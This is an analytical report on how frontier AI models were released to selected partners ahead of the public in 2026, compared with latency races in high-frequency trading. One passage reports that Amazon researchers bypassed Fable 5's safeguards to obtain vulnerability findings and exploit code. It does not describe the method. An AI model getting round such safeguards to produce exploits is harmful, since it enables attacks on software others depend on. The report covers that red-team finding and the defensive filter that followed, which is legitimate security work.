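# Staggered access to frontier AI: who gains and what it does to stability

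## What staggered access is, and the market terms needed to judge it

Staggered access is any arrangement under which some users get an AI model, or its full abilities, before others or instead of them. It mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages in 2019 so that people could study each version before the next one arrived. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, treats the restricted releases of 2026 as more a consolidation of that practice than a break with it. The US government began to influence who gets a model, and when, only in 2026.

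A gated model is a model, or a version of one with fewer safeguards, that only approved organisations may use. General release is when any paying customer can first use a model. The head start is the time between the first outside users' access and everyone else's.

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at that date, to about twenty partners. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the US government had approved each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) put it more mildly, saying that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government and was starting small at the government's request. If twenty firms can use a much better model for some weeks before their rivals can, do they gain anything that lasts once the rivals catch up? Who is worse off as a result? And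 does the system around them, whether a stock market or the world's networked software, become more fragile?

### Four ways to stagger access

The GPT-5.6 preview staggered access by time. The partners got the model first, and OpenAI intended to release the same model to everyone within weeks. OpenAI nevertheless objected to making this a lasting practice, arguing that ordinary users, businesses, security teams and partners abroad go without the strongest tools while they wait.

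Access can also differ by capability. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Any customer could use Fable 5, but separate programs detected requests that involved cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that appeared aimed at copying the model's abilities, and redirected them to an older model. Approved cyber-defence organisations got Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards. By Anthropic's early count, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no redirection, and in those sessions the two versions performed effectively alike. Being limited to Fable 5 therefore made almost no difference to a retailer but denied a security company the cybersecurity capabilities it wanted.

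On 12 June 2026, three days after that launch, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. RUSI reports that Anthropic suspended access for all customers, including Americans, to avoid the difficulties of complying.

Ownership is the least visible reason for a difference in access, because the developer uses its own model before any release. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, from 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The first partners got access on 7 April, through the defensive security programme Project Glasswing. Those six weeks are not part of the head start as defined above, because no outsider had the model yet. *Model access for third-parties*,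 an essay on AI safety research, calls the difference in access between a laboratory's employees and outsiders the "model access gap" and warns that it may grow.

These arrangements end in different ways, which affects whether an advantage lasts. A preview has an end date, or at least the promise of one. A version with fewer safeguards stays exclusive until the developer finds safeguards it trusts, and a nationality rule lasts until a government withdraws it. The developer's private lead returns with each new model. In practice, the forms also combine. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, expects a queue: US national-security agencies, then trusted defenders (mostly US firms), then companies that pass identity and security checks, and finally everyone else, perhaps only through limited products such as chatbots. Leicht doubts that better security alone would end the queue. Serving a frontier model takes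 scarce chips, so each additional user adds to the developer's costs, unlike another copy of an ordinary program.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a formal model of competition in AI markets, uses two quantities to describe how unequal access is at a given moment, the tier gap and partner exclusivity. The tier gap, τ, is how much better the gated model performs on a stated test than the best generally released model. Exclusivity, κ, is the fraction of paying customers who cannot use the gated model, from 0 (open to all) to 1. In the paper's analysis, staggered access produces extra profit only if τ·κ is above zero, which means the gated model must be better than the released one and some customers must be shut out of it.

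Exclusivity doesn't account for which customers get access. If a developer has 100,000 paying customers and admits twenty, κ is 0.9998 whoever the twenty are, but a firm cares more about whether its direct competitors are among them. When some banks without Mythos Preview asked in April 2026 whether JPMorgan had received an advantage, Goldman Sachs already had the model too and Citigroup was reportedly testing it, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. Any advantage these banks had was therefore mostly over banks without access, rather than over one another.

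### Distribution and stability

Distribution means who gains and who loses. The selected firms, their customers and the developer may gain. Rivals and their customers may lose, and so, less obviously, may the developer. The policy writer Dean Ball, in a passage that Willison (2026) reposted, argued that a laboratory has only a short period to earn back a model's cost before competitors catch up and margins shrink, and that every week of restricted release uses up part of that period. Stability is a separate question of whether the arrangement reduces or amplifies the damage from a shock, such as sudden bad news or the discovery of a serious flaw in common software.

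Unequal access to a model can be more stable than equal access. When a new model makes a software flaw easy to find, the defender has to find the flaw and then write, test and install a repair, while the attacker needs only a working attack. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) builds a game on this difference, in which a laboratory chooses how to release a model and a defender and an attacker then compete. Equal improvements in capability speed up the attacker's whole task more than the defender's, so simultaneous release favours attack, and giving the defender the model early provides a protective head start. Early release to defenders was the laboratory's best choice in 80 to 95% of the simulated cases, but those percentages deserve caution because the inputs were estimates elicited from language models, not data from observed attacks.

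In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a welfare model of AI release, defenders benefit from an exclusive head start only if they install their protection before attackers find a substitute model and before the public release. If the chosen firms have exclusive access for six weeks but need eight to repair their systems, the exclusion harms outsiders to some extent and adds little safety.

Equal access can fail in the opposite way. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, used the Minority Game, in which an odd number of players repeatedly choose side A or side B and those on the less crowded side win. Some players run a weaker model and lean predictably: each picks the popular side with probability ½ + ε. The others run a stronger model, detect the lean and bet against it with probability q. As the share of strong players, f, rises, their bets offset the crowd's lean,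 and the two cancel at

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

With the illustrative values ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, f* is one quarter. The expected split is then 60–40 when nobody has the better model, 50–50 when a quarter of the players have it, and 80–20 in the opposite direction when all of them do. In this example, the split is most balanced when only some players have the model, and crowding is worst when everyone has it. This result depends on every player with the better model following the same rule without allowing for the others. They would avoid the crowding if they spread themselves across both sides.

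Chong and colleagues tested whether real models spread themselves out in a pilot with eleven players, some using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest using the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro player had a small and noisy advantage, two or three had none, and six did worse than the Flash-Lite players. This suggests that copies of one model act alike. It is weaker evidence that the stronger model takes the crowd into account, because the same reversal appeared in a control where the shared rule ignored the crowd. The game, with eleven players and one pair of models, is also much simpler than a market.

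### The vocabulary of an exchange

Most stock exchanges keep an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. A computer processes incoming messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose the book for a share contains an offer to buy 100 shares at $10.00, an offer to sell 100 at $10.02 and another to sell 200 at $10.03. An investor sends an order to buy 100 shares at the best available price. The computer matches it with the offer at $10.02, which then leaves the book, and the next buyer has to pay $10.03.

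The spread is the gap between the best prices at which one can buy and sell a share. In the example, it was two cents before the trade and three cents after. It is a cost to investors, since anyone who bought a share and immediately sold it back would lose that amount. A market maker is a firm that keeps standing offers to buy and to sell, and earns the spread in return for being ready to trade. Its risk is that news arrives before it can update its offers.

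Latency therefore matters. It is the delay between an event and when a trader's response reaches the exchange. The broker Interactive Brokers describes high-frequency trading as computer-driven trading with very short holding periods and many orders for each completed trade. High-frequency trading firms pay for fast networks and for co-location, which means placing their own machines next to the exchange's.

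Price discovery is the process by which new information gets into prices. An analyst who finds out that a company is in trouble and sells its shares pushes the price towards a more accurate value, and the profit on the sale pays for the research. A rent is profit from holding a scarce position, beyond what is needed to get the service provided. In *A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate*, the economist Eric Budish (2015) accepts profit from information that others lack, but argues that "symmetric information is supposed to get into prices for free". When everyone sees the same public news and the fastest firm profits by trading against an offer that its owner has not had time to change, Budish counts the profit as a rent, which investors end up paying through wider spreads.

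The seller of a scarce position can collect a rent as well. *Will the Market Fix the Market?*, a paper on competition between exchanges, presents a model in which competition holds trading fees down but exchanges still earn economic profits by selling speed technology. Those profits also give them a reason not to adopt a market design that would make speed worthless. It is harder to tell whether an AI developer's income from a gated model is a rent in this sense. If Ball is right that developers have only a short period to recover their costs, part of what looks like a rent may be the payment needed to get the next model built.

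### Why people compare AI access with trading speed

In both settings, a temporary lead over competitors has commercial value, a gatekeeper decides who can have it, and those without it suspect that they are worse off as a result. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said that "trusted partner" status, which gives companies models before their public release, may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. The two settings also overlap, since IMC, an electronic trading firm, was among the companies whose test results Anthropic quoted when it launched Fable 5.

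*The HFT Economy*, an essay on business competition, goes further and presents the structure of high-frequency trading as a model of what cheap AI will do to every market for mental work. It likens the rapid copying of AI products to latency arbitrage, which means profiting from public information a moment before others can change their quotes. The essay is mainly about developers who copy one another and firms that use AI to undercut competitors, and it hardly discusses staggered access, in which a developer or government lets some customers in early. It also expects competition to erode the profits, whereas Budish found in exchange data from 2005 to 2011 that competition raised the speed a trader needed to win but did not make the opportunities smaller or rarer.

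Two differences could invalidate the comparison, and both need testing. The first is that races on an exchange last microseconds, while AI leads last weeks or months. A trader with a lead of a few microseconds can only accept someone else's outdated offer or withdraw their own. A firm with a six-week lead can repair its software, build a product and sign up customers, and some of those gains will last after the head start ends. But six weeks also gives the excluded firms time to react, for instance by turning to another developer's model.

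A rival may soon offer everyone a model as good as the gated one. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the leading developer's median frontier release came one week after a rival's. In the paper's economic model, the lead changes hands between two and twelve times a year, depending on what a release costs. These figures describe one developer's lead over another, and a customer's head start over its competitors may be longer or shorter. They still matter for the claim in *The Inference Bottleneck* that profits from a gated model persist for as long as the provider withholds it, because that claim holds only while no rival offers everyone an equally good alternative.

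The difference in time scale also limits how far better AI can help firms compete on speed. Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*, drawing on an interview with Ron Minsky of the trading firm Jane Street, notes that large language models are powerful but comparatively slow. Jane Street uses its models to estimate what an asset is worth, so an advantage there looks more like an analyst's than like that of a firm with a faster network connection.

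The other difference is that much trading speed only moves money between traders, whereas AI also produces things. Stripe, a payments company that tested Fable 5 early, reported that the model took a day to make a code change that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic says that its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. Both figures come from the developer's launch announcement, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) provides firmer evidence by comparing firms in Project Glasswing with Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms excluded. Within six months, the firms with access had more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to the excluded firms, with the largest increase among high-impact flaws. Some of the benefit also reached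 outsiders, because researchers displaced by the model went to look for flaws in other code.

Trading can also produce value, though, and AI can be used mainly to transfer it. A market maker that updates its offers quickly can help price discovery. A bank that uses a gated model to repair its own systems produces something, but if it uses the same model to reprice a bond a day before its competitors, it mostly takes money from whoever sold it the bond.

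## How access to frontier models was staggered in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that the company expected less careful actors to have similar abilities before long. Anthropic gave the model to organisations whose software many others depend on, so that they could fix flaws in that software first. It named eleven outside launch partners: the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorgan Chase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build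 or maintain critical software also got access.

Anthropic presented the programme as its own initiative, though it was discussing the model's abilities with US officials at the time. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. Tokens are the fragments of text by which developers bill. Anthropic gave partners access to find and fix weaknesses in important systems, and expected them to share what they learned where they could.

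Counting from the announcement on 7 April understates the partners' lead, because many of them had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic was therefore the only user for less than the six weeks between first internal use on 24 February and the announcement.

OpenAI took a different approach a week later, favouring identity checks and published criteria over hand-picked users. It argued against deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves. Its programme for security workers, Trusted Access for Cyber, had begun in February. On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members who gave further proof of their credentials could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse a compiled program without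 its source code. OpenAI still released the new model first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* (2026) dates the ordinary GPT-5.4 to 5 March, 40 days before the gated variant, so nobody had a head start on GPT-5.4 itself. OpenAI held back only a variant that would do more sensitive work, whereas Anthropic held back its whole model.

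On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, and some defenders of critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission. OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to beat GPT-5.5 on every cybersecurity test, because it had trained the variant mainly to be more permissive. The gap between the two is therefore small on tasks that both accept, but very large for a penetration tester whose requests the ordinary version refuses.

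### Glasswing grows, and a public version follows

On 2 June, eight weeks after its first partners received Mythos Preview, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The expansion brought in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware firms, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA also received access.

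About 200 organisations is a small fraction of those with something to defend. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It kept access restricted because it didn't have safeguards good enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did.

Seven days later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. The release was compatible with its earlier position only because Fable 5's safeguards were imprecise. Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but it launched with strong ones that also caught harmless requests. For instance, most biology and chemistry questions went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, whether or not they were dangerous. Accepting these false alarms let the company sell the rest of the model's abilities immediately.

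Fable 5 reached the public 63 days after the Glasswing announcement. Anthropic described Mythos 5, its counterpart without the safeguards, as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Any paying customer could therefore now match the first partners in ordinary work such as programming or financial analysis. The second group of partners, admitted on 2 June, had been at most a week ahead in such work. Because Anthropic had granted access for security, the 63 days gave a commercial lead only to partners who used the model for other purposes or gained customers through better security. The partners kept their lead in cybersecurity after the public release, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company had no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to more vetted users.

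### The US government becomes a gatekeeper

On the day Glasswing expanded, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days, by 1 August. Under the scheme, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model next. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or any other requirement for advance permission.

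The 30 days end when partners get access, not at general release. The order does not limit how long partners may have a model before the public does. If a developer used the full 30 days and then ran a two-week preview for partners, federal agencies would get the model about six weeks before ordinary customers. The 30-day period was a compromise. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

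The government intervened twice before the scheme was due, first with a directive on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive arrived at 5:21 pm, took effect immediately and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

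Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the demonstration code. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but if the results are right, the government withdrew a frontier model over something customers could already get from cheaper ones. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

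Access returned in an order that favoured Americans. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after 19 days offline. For up to five days, selected American organisations could use Mythos 5, the stronger version, while most Americans and all customers elsewhere had neither model. Glasswing's foreign partners waited longer, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to readmit them. They may have kept the older Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said on 12 June that its other models remained available.

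The second intervention was the GPT-5.6 preview for about twenty partners, which began on 26 June, the day the government approved Mythos 5 for those US organisations. During the preview, the public had no access to the flagship or to Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models in the series, one of which was small and fast. Partners could use the models through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool Codex, but not yet in ChatGPT.

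General release began on 9 July, so the head start lasted 13 days. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model during that time and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the commerce secretary, treasury secretary and national cyber director took part in the approval. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday* reported that the Commerce Department cleared the launch after the extra tests and that there were still no binding standards for such releases.

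Quartz judged that this went beyond the voluntary framework, and the wording of the order supports that reading. The order provides for officials to help choose early partners, but not for cabinet members to decide when the public may have a model. OpenAI agreed to the arrangement, but two weeks earlier the same government had forced a competitor's best models off the market, which probably made the request harder to refuse. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported the two cases together.

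### From withheld models to withheld abilities

On 21 August, 136 days after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic began running its gated model, Mythos 5, inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. This gave any company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan the model's defensive results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest when someone can steer the model directly, and much lower when they receive only a patch or an alert. Unlike Glasswing partners, Enterprise customers could not ask the model to build an attack to check whether a flaw was real.

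Anthropic released the public and gated versions of its next model together on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 went to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic also narrowed the safeguards, promising 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Part of the gap between public and gated access in June came from cautious filters blocking harmless work, and that part shrank within three months.

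Access to the gated version also changed on 6 October, 182 days after Anthropic announced its first partners. Qualifying security teams could now apply to an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access, and existing Glasswing members moved to its Specialized Access tier. An application process is more open than an invitation, though the developer still decides who qualifies.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as in June, with one model under two names, but organisations can now apply for Mythos through the cyber programme or a parallel one for the life sciences. Anthropic had designed the June exemptions to be separate, so that an approved biologist would get answers about biology while the cybersecurity filters stayed on.

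Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* suggests that the gap between tiers has become narrow outside the protected subjects. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. For cybersecurity, the company published only the Mythos score, 76.3% on one test, so the gap can't be calculated. In June, however, its filters had stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, so the gap on those tasks equaled the gated model's full score.

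Since June, both versions have cost the same, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so Anthropic charges no premium per token for the gated one. Mythos Preview had cost about three times as much once the free credits ran out. If scarce access yields a rent, Anthropic isn't collecting it through the list price. The rent may go to the admitted customers, or Anthropic may benefit through their loyalty and larger orders.

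OpenAI appears to have kept a separate line of models for security work. Anthropic's comparison includes a model called GPT-6 Cyber alongside the general GPT-6 Astra, but the name alone does not establish who can use it or on what terms. The comparison lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on general tests and gives no cybersecurity score for it, which is no evidence either way about whether Google runs a similar programme. Google received access through Glasswing from the programme's first day, although it competes with Anthropic in frontier models.

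### Leads that the release dates miss

Even when a model is released to all customers on the same day, some may have started using it earlier. Anthropic let some companies test Fable 5 before its release, and the launch announcement includes their results but not the dates their access began. They included GitHub and the payments and trading firms mentioned earlier. Unlike the Glasswing partners, these companies tested the model on their ordinary business. Fable 5.2 also had testers before its launch. A few days of testing might only help a firm plan its purchases, while several weeks would let it build and tune a product.

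Developers can ration speed as well as ability. OpenAI announced a version of GPT-5.6 on Cerebras chips that would produce up to 750 tokens per second, and said that only selected customers would get it at first. Anthropic sells a fast mode for its 5.2 models that is up to two and a half times as quick, at twice the price. Anyone willing to pay can use the fast mode of Fable 5.2, so the main limit on access is price rather than selection by Anthropic.

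The developer's own lead is harder to measure. Before Anthropic released the 5.2 models, its engineers used them to complete software migrations that they considered otherwise infeasible, and to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In June its protein designers were using Mythos 5 while the first outside biologists were still waiting for their programme to open. The executive order does little about this lead, because its 30 days count back from a planned release to partners, and a model that a developer intends to keep for itself has no such date.

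Each head start in the table runs from the announced date of outside access to the general release of the same model, or of a public version with comparable general abilities. If a developer immediately released a guarded version, there is no head start in general work, but the lead in the withheld subjects has no end date.

| Episode in 2026 | Who decided | Who got in | Head start | What others lacked |
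|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Anthropic | About 50 organisations | At least 63 days, until Fable 5; no end date for cyber abilities | The whole model |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, 14 April | OpenAI | Vetted users in the top tiers of a programme for thousands of people and hundreds of teams | None on GPT-5.4, public since 5 March; no end date for the variant | Permission for sensitive security work |
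| Glasswing expansion, 2 June | Anthropic, after working with the US government | About 150 more organisations | At most 7 days, until Fable 5; no end date for cyber abilities | The whole model |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | Anthropic, working with the US government | Glasswing partners for Mythos 5 | 0 days in general work | Cyber abilities; most biology and chemistry |
| Return after the 12 June directive | US government | A set of US organisations, approved on 26 June | Up to 5 days, until Fable 5 returned on 1 July | Both models |
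| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | OpenAI, at the US government's request | About 20 partners | 13 days, until 9 July | Three whole models |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Anthropic | Vetted partners for Mythos 5.1 | 0 days in general work | Some cyber and biology abilities |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Anthropic | Organisations that pass verification for Mythos 5.2 | 0 days in general work | Some cyber and biology abilities |

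## How a tiny speed advantage becomes a profit in trading

The AI head starts of 2026 lasted days or weeks, but trading firms pay large sums for leads of a few thousandths of a second. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a fibre-optic line between New York and Chicago that ran almost straight, while older cables followed railway tracks and went round mountains. The company advertised 825 miles of fibre and a round trip of 13.33 milliseconds (Spread Networks, 2010). An early draft of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) reports that the line cost an estimated $300 million and cut the round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13.

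Almost nothing about a company's prospects changes in three milliseconds. Budish (2023) notes in *Viewpoint* that companies report quarterly earnings about once every eight billion milliseconds, and after the market has closed. In the published version of the paper, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) attribute the cable's value to the way exchanges process orders.

### The race to an outdated quote

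A futures contract that trades in Chicago and SPY, a fund whose shares trade in the New York area, both track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Their prices move almost exactly together over a day, an hour or even a minute, but the link nearly disappears at very short intervals. In 2011 the median correlation between their returns was 0.09 over ten milliseconds and less than 0.01 over one millisecond. Each security has its own order book, and nothing moves both prices at once. When one price changes, a trader has to see it and send an order to the other market.

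On 9 August 2011, for example, the futures price jumped by about 2.5 index points while the fund's price did not change. Each share of the fund tracks a tenth of the index, so it was worth about 25 cents more than its quoted price. The first trader to buy the fund and sell the future could keep most of the difference.

The 2015 model reduces this to a single share and a public signal of what the share is worth. Investors with no special knowledge of the share arrive at random to buy or sell one. N trading firms with equally fast equipment all see the signal at the same moment. One acts as market maker, and the other N−1 wait for its quotes to go out of date.

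Suppose the share is worth $10.00, and the market maker offers to buy at $9.99 and sell at $10.01. The signal then jumps to $10.10. The market maker sends a message to cancel its $10.01 offer, and at the same instant each of the other firms sends a message to accept it. The exchange processes the messages one at a time. Each of the N messages is equally likely to be first, and only one is the cancellation, so the market maker loses with probability (N−1)/N, which is half the time against one rival and nine times in ten against nine. If a rival's message is first, that rival pays $10.01 for a share worth $10.10 and makes 9 cents.

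Budish and his co-authors call this sniping. The market maker loses money to firms that learned the same thing at the same time, whereas in older theories of the spread it loses to traders who know more than it does. Buying the best equipment available does not protect it when its rivals have bought the same.

### How sniping sets the spread

The market maker recovers these losses from investors. An investor who buys at $10.01 or sells at $9.99 gives up one cent relative to the share's value, which is half the spread. If s is the spread, λ_invest the rate at which investors arrive, λ_jump the rate at which the signal jumps and J the size of a jump, the market is in equilibrium when

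λ_invest × s/2 = λ_jump × Pr(J > s/2) × E(J − s/2 | J > s/2).

The left side is what investors pay per minute. The right side is the rate of jumps multiplied by the expected profit from trading against an outdated quote. That profit is zero when a jump is smaller than half the spread, because trading against the old quote would then lose money.

More rivals make the market maker lose more often, but N does not appear in the equation because any firm can choose to be the market maker or a sniper, so both roles must pay equally well. The market maker collects the left side and loses the right side (N−1)/N of the time, while each sniper wins the right side 1/N of the time. These payoffs are equal only when the left side equals the right side, whatever N is. The market maker therefore does as well as each sniper, and investors bear the cost.

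Suppose a share's value jumps by 10 cents once a minute, and investors make nine trades a minute. If h is the half-spread in cents, the condition becomes 9h = 10 − h, so h is 1 cent. Investors pay 9 cents a minute, and the firms compete for a prize of 9 cents a minute.

Competition keeps h at that level. At a half-spread of 2 cents, investors would pay 18 cents a minute while an outdated quote would yield only 8, so snipers would undercut the market maker to take its place. At half a cent, the market maker would earn 4.5 cents and risk losing 9.5, so it would do better as a sniper.

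Sniping also makes it expensive to trade in quantity. Suppose only three of the nine investors want a second share. If the market maker offers two shares, snipers take both whenever the quote is out of date, but the second share earns the half-spread only three times a minute. The market maker breaks even on the second share when 3h = 10 − h, which gives a half-spread of 2.5 cents. It will therefore offer few shares at its best price and charge more for the rest. The spread on heavily traded American shares generally cannot fall below one cent. Where the spread is already at that minimum, sniping reduces the number of shares on offer.

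### Paying to be faster

So far every firm has had the same equipment for free. Now suppose that a firm must pay c per minute for a fast connection and that a firm without one always loses the race. Firms will enter as long as their share of the prize exceeds the cost, which gives a second condition:

λ_invest × s/2 = N × c.

Total spending on speed equals the total prize, and investors pay all of it through the spread. If speed costs each firm 0.9 cents a minute in the example, ten firms enter, one as the market maker and nine as snipers. Each sniper wins a tenth of the 9-cent prize, or 0.9 cents. The market maker takes 9 cents from investors and loses 8.1 to the snipers, which also leaves it with 0.9. Every firm therefore breaks even after paying for speed.

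If new technology halves each firm's cost of speed to 0.45 cents a minute, twenty firms enter instead of ten. The industry still spends 9 cents a minute, and investors save nothing because the half-spread is still 1 cent.

These amounts are per share on offer. If each investor trades 1,000 shares and the market maker offers that many, the prize is $90 a minute, or nearly $9 million over a year of 250 trading days. A cable that improves a firm's chances of winning such prizes in hundreds of securities can easily be worth buying.

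Firms would gain if they could all agree to stay slow. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) models their choice as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves everyone worse off. Suppose only two firms compete for 9 cents. If neither buys the fast connection, they make 4.5 cents each. If one buys it, that firm takes all 9 cents and keeps 8.1 after paying for the connection, while the other gets nothing. If both buy it, each keeps 3.6 cents. Buying is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms buy and end up with 3.6 cents instead of 4.5.

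*Microwave Trading* (2013), by the broker Themis Trading, relays remarks that an unnamed high-frequency trading executive made to the Chicago Tribune. The executive would have preferred everyone to use the same line between the two cities, because the race cut into profits, but felt forced to take part. Themis was a critic of high-frequency trading and chose the quotation to make a point, but the executive had little reason to disparage the business.

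Researchers can rarely check how much firms spend on speed, because firms keep those investments private. Blockchains leave a better record, because traders there often submit the same transaction many times in the hope that one copy arrives first, and the failed copies are public. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) studies Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, after it began auctioning a 200-millisecond advantage. Duplicate submissions fell relative to comparable networks, which is what one would expect if traders had been spending money to be first and could now buy that advantage directly.

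### Seven years of a faster and faster race

If the available profit does not depend on how fast the firms are, competition should shorten arbitrage opportunities without making them less profitable. Budish and his co-authors tested this with exchange data on the S&P 500 future and SPY from 2005 to 2011. The median opportunity's duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit stayed near 0.08 index points per unit traded, which is $4 on one futures contract at $50 a point. The number of opportunities rose and fell almost entirely with market volatility.

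Budish and colleagues counted about a thousand opportunities a day, worth roughly $75 million a year in total, or around $300 each. They extrapolated to billions of dollars a year across all similar trades, but called this a back-of-the-envelope figure. There are certainly many such trades, including the pairs they list in Treasury bonds, currencies, gold and oil. The same fund also trades on several exchanges, so a price change on one leaves outdated quotes on the others.

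Some evidence does not fit a constant prize. *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest, 2013) quotes a market analyst's estimate that the revenue of high-frequency trading firms fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.8 billion in 2012, which the analyst blamed on competition and lower trading volume. In the model, competition reduces what firms keep after paying for speed, but not their revenue. But the estimates are very uncertain (others for 2009 went as high as $25 billion), and these firms also earn money in ways other than sniping.

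Cryptocurrency exchanges provide a clearer exception. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) examined a form of arbitrage that takes several trades in a row. On Binance, the typical gap between a trader's first and second trade shrank from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10, and the profit per sequence also fell. The shorter gap may not be due to speed alone, since some traders may have started to send the second order before hearing that the first had gone through. Still, the fall in profit suggests that the constant profit on the S&P 500 pair need not hold in other markets or periods.

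Microwave networks soon overtook the New York–Chicago cable, because signals travel faster through air than through glass. Firms began linking the two cities with chains of microwave towers in 2011. Laughlin and colleagues measured how quickly share orders near New York responded to price changes in Chicago, and estimated that the microwave networks carried a signal one way in 4.2 to 5.2 milliseconds. The cable took about 6.65 milliseconds, and earlier routes took at least 7.25. The physical limit is 3.93.

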